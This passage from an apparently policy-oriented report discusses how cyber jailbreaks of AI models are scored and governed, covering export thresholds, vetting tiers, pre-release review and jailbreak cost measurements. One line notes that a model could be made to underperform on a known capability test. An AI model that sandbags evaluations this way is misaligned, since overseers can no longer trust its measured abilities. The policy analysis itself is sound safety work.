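| Anthropic | Ease of weaponisation | Medium: a simple prompt, then several manual steps | High, if the model can run the attack itself |
| Anthropic | Discoverability | High: programmers make the same request every day | Zero while the testers keep it secret |
| CNAS | Universality | A few kinds of prompt in one field | Every kind of hacking prompt, and perhaps other fields |
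| CNAS | Depth | Short exchanges, as far as anyone has shown | Long tasks |
| CNAS | Unlocks | Mild | Severe |
| CNAS | Diffusion | Wide, now that the method is public | One team |

Anthropic's scale assigns level 0 to any jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain, however easy it is to use. Without that rule, Amazon's bypass would have scored points for its simplicity. Hayum's scale has no such rule, so officials would have to weigh small capability gains against wide diffusion themselves.

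The score of zero is only as reliable as Anthropic's tests, which covered only a few simple flaws. A company also has a reason to give low scores to jailbreaks of its own model. Hayum would have CAISI and the NSA do the assessment, which seems better, at least when someone proposes taking a model off the market.

Capability gain handles shared abilities well, because the score falls as soon as a free model catches up, but shared jailbreaks are harder to score. Suppose only OpenAI and Anthropic have models that can take over well-defended networks, and the same prompt jailbreaks both. Each company could cite the other's model as an existing alternative and score the jailbreak zero, although attackers would have gained a great deal. To avoid this, the comparison should count only what attackers could do without that jailbreak.

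Neither scale gives points for the number of models a jailbreak works on. The *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* from 0din.ai, which runs a bounty programme for jailbreaks, does. Its score out of 10 is:

10 × (0.25 × vendors affected + 0.15 × models affected + 0.3 × subjects affected + 0.3 × quality of the answers)

Each quantity is a share between 0 and 1. A jailbreak that works on every subject tested and gets answers of 80% quality scores 6.05 if it affects one vendor out of five and one model out of ten, and 9.4 if it affects every vendor and model.

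This formula is a sensible way to decide how many companies need a warning, but a poor guide to whether officials should switch a model off, because it doesn't account for whether attackers could already get the same answers elsewhere. None of the five standard tests involves hacking, and one is getting a model to reproduce part of a Harry Potter book.

Someone also has to pass the warning on. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, most labs exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Anthropic's programme for Fable 5 pays nothing, but it explicitly allows researchers to report the same jailbreak to other affected companies.

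In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, proposed its own rating system, modelled on the one that security teams use for software flaws. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026). Those are close to three of Anthropic's four criteria. The system is still a proposal, and it wouldn't bind any government. But a published score would at least give a company something specific to dispute, which Anthropic lacked on June 12.

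### One threshold for every developer

Lutnick's letter applied only to Anthropic and gave other developers no test for their own models. Mayer Brown suggests that once Commerce has identified the technical features that worry it, BIS could publish a control under 0Y521, a holding category in the export regulations. Every developer could then check before a launch whether its model exceeded the published threshold.

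Suppose a rule covered any model that could run arbitrary code by exploiting at least ten of the 41 browser flaws in ExploitBench. Mythos Preview, which did so with 21, would have met that threshold in April, and no other model tested under the same conditions would have. Once a model from OpenAI or Google reached ten, the rule would cover it too, without a new letter.

A fixed threshold would become outdated as models improved. A score that only one model could reach in April 2026 might be ordinary a year later, and the control would then cover many American models that were no better than open-weight ones. Commerce could avoid this by ending the control once an open-weight model passes the same test.

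Choosing the threshold would be difficult. The Frontier Model Forum reports that all its members' published frameworks identify advanced cyber threats as a key risk, but that setting and evaluating thresholds for them can be challenging. Developers could also train a model for a test they knew about, or make it underperform on it.

That is an argument for keeping the test secret, and the June 2 order uses a classified threshold. But developers can't prepare for a threshold they don't know. RUSI contrasts the order with the EU's AI Act, which states publicly when the AI Office may demand information about a model or evaluate it. A government can publish its powers and procedures while keeping the test questions secret.

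Even a well-drafted threshold wouldn't bind developers outside the US. Moonshot and Z.ai can publish weights in China without permission from BIS, and a Wassenaar list wouldn't bind them either. A threshold also wouldn't settle whether using a hosted model counts as an export.

A rule for a whole class of models could instead set a minimum standard for safeguards. In July the research group FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions to measure how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards on Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those on Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro were each broken for under $300.

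Fable 5 already had its new classifier when it was tested, so the test can't show how it would have done in June. The test also measured safeguards, not hacking ability, and a jailbroken Grok may be much less useful to an attacker than a jailbroken Fable. Still, anyone who would settle for Grok or Gemini loses little when a government switches off Fable.

FAR.AI proposes a minimum standard consisting only of defences that some developers already use, so a company would find it hard to argue that it couldn't meet the standard. Suppose jailbreaking costs $50,000 on two models and $300 on two others. Doubling the cost on the stronger two makes no difference to an attacker who would accept any of the four. Raising the cost on the weaker two to $5,000 makes the cheapest jailbreak almost 17 times as expensive.

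Export law is a bad fit for such a standard, since an American attacker can use a poorly guarded model as easily as a foreign attacker can. The standard would probably require a new law or an agreement among developers. It also couldn't prevent misuse of weights people have already downloaded, because whoever runs them can leave the safeguards out.

### Who gets the stronger version

The same request can be legitimate from one person and criminal from another, and a classifier can't distinguish the two. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four categories. It prohibits uses such as ransomware and sabotaging water systems. It treats penetration testing, building exploits and testing industrial control systems as "high-risk dual use", because security professionals do these things every day with the owner's permission. Fable 5 blocks these requests too, until Anthropic has better ways to limit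 them to "known good actors". Fable 5 also blocks many low-risk requests as a safety margin, and is meant to allow benign ones such as debugging.

Companies have responded by offering tiers of access, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI set up a scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber for GPT-5.5, as well as the specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber, according to RUSI.

Anthropic described the organisations that got Mythos 5 back on June 26 as US organisations that "operate and defend critical infrastructure", which gives some idea of who qualifies. A power company fits that description, but a volunteer who maintains a widely used open-source library probably doesn't, even if the power company depends on her code. A small security firm or a hospital in another country probably doesn't either.

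RUSI accepts that there are reasonable arguments for access tiers, but asks who sets them, by what published criteria, and what people can do if a company refuses them access. Some security researchers with access have complained that they don't know what kind of access they have or how freely they may test the model. Published criteria and an appeals process would fix part of this without letting in anyone unsuitable.

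Vetting keeps attackers away from Mythos 5 and lets defenders use a version with fewer refusals. The first benefit ends once attackers can download an equally good model. The second lasts, because attackers who run open-weight models face no classifier. Companies should therefore vet strictly while few models have an ability and make access much easier once it is common. In both cases they need to know what someone does and who authorised it, which nationality doesn't reveal.

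### Review before release

Agencies met their August 1 deadline to finish the detailed framework for voluntary review of new models under the June 2 order. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House wouldn't disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

Officials went through the framework with staff from large technology companies on August 4. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview, and that by September a coalition from the left and right was asking for the framework to be published. It was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. This secrecy favours the big companies because they can prepare for a review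 that their smaller rivals know almost nothing about.

The review covers more than one developer, so it suits shared weaknesses better than a letter to Anthropic does. Testers could try the same jailbreaks on each new model and warn every company whose model failed. But three people familiar with the policy said it exempts open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*).

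There is a reasonable case for that exemption today, because open-weight models are behind the best American ones and the government can't make a Chinese company submit its weights for review. But review before release matters more for open weights than for a hosted model, because nobody can take them back afterwards. The exemption would let an American developer skip that review even for weights as capable as Mythos 5.

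OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 is an early example of how a review might affect a launch. The company showed the model to the government and, at officials' request, limited the June 26 release to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government. OpenAI called this a "short-term step" and expected wider availability within weeks, Mayer Brown reported. FAR.AI included GPT-5.6 Sol in tests it published on July 29, so at least some outside testers had access by then.

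A limited first release is less disruptive than the June 12 letter because it doesn't take away something people already rely on. A British hospital might wait longer for GPT-5.6, but it wouldn't lose a tool overnight. The delay still hurts defenders outside the first group, and it holds attackers back only if they don't have an equivalent model.

HSF Kramer questions how voluntary the review is when companies know that export controls may follow if they don't take part. The law firm notes that Anthropic gave the government a preview of its model and still received the letter. Taking part therefore doesn't guarantee that a company will avoid controls, though it may do so anyway to stay on good terms with a large customer. Developers would have a better reason to cooperate if the government committed not to restrict a reviewed model without new evidence.

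### The September accord

On September 29, President Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns Grok's developer xAI, made promises about internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

The accord had no deadlines until the government's AI task force met the companies on December 3. By December 31, each company must form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models, according to Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies also set January dates for board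 reviews, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty. The White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force when the companies signed, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells accredited assessments of AI systems, so it would benefit from a stricter rule. But her question is a good one, because a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can pick a lenient one unless someone sets standards for auditors too.

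The accord could help with shared weaknesses because it covers six companies, including the makers of both models that FAR.AI broke for under $300. How much it helps depends on the January standards. If they require only a safety team and regular reports to the board, a company could comply and still sell a model that is cheap to jailbreak. If they set a minimum level of resistance to attack, they could remove the easiest American substitutes, but Chinese models would still be available because their developers haven't signed.

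### What a government can still control after weights are public

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, even though developers lose control of a model's weights once they publish them. A chokepoint is something developers or users need and a government can restrict. For AI models, the most obvious one is the supply of advanced chips.

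Chip controls can limit the training of models much more than their use. Ten Nvidia H100 chips, which typically have 80 gigabytes of memory each, can hold the 744 gigabytes of GLM-5.2's weights. BIS's November rule on remote access applies above roughly 760 H100s, or 76 times as many. An attacker who runs a downloaded model will stay far below that limit, while a lab that trains a large new model may need thousands of chips.

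A chip control can't remove a substitute people have already downloaded, but it may delay the next one. It slows every restricted lab that depends on the same chips, so its effect extends beyond one company's model. Lowering the threshold to catch attackers wouldn't work well, because an attacker's order for ten chips looks like thousands of legitimate orders.

### Repairing the software

Fixing software flaws is the one measure that works better when models share weaknesses. Suppose five models can each find 100 flaws in a program. If they all find the same 100, fixing those flaws protects against all five models, while a government that switches off one model doesn't help, because attackers can find the same flaws with the other four. If each model finds a different 100, defenders have 500 flaws to fix, and switching off one model keeps 100 of them from attackers.

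Hayum includes this kind of work among the responses a government should consider after a serious jailbreak. If the jailbreak enables more people to attack, officials can help secure the systems attackers are most likely to target. This would still help if attackers later switched to a Chinese model, and it wouldn't require anyone to prove that the jailbroken model was unique.

Much of the defensive work has little to do with advanced AI, since an attacker can use a stolen password without an AI model. RUSI worries that focusing on the strongest models could leave basic measures undone, such as proper authentication, resistance to phishing and checks on software bought from suppliers.

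The main objection is that repairs are slow, as the backlog of reports from Project Glasswing shows. More money would help only if it paid for people to check reports, write patches and install them, because another model that finds flaws would add to the backlog.

The June 2 order also set up a clearinghouse where government agencies handle information about software flaws, and Anthropic has agreed to take part. If other developers joined, the clearinghouse could compare what their models find. Maintainers could then first fix the serious flaws that several models found independently, because attackers are more likely to find those too.
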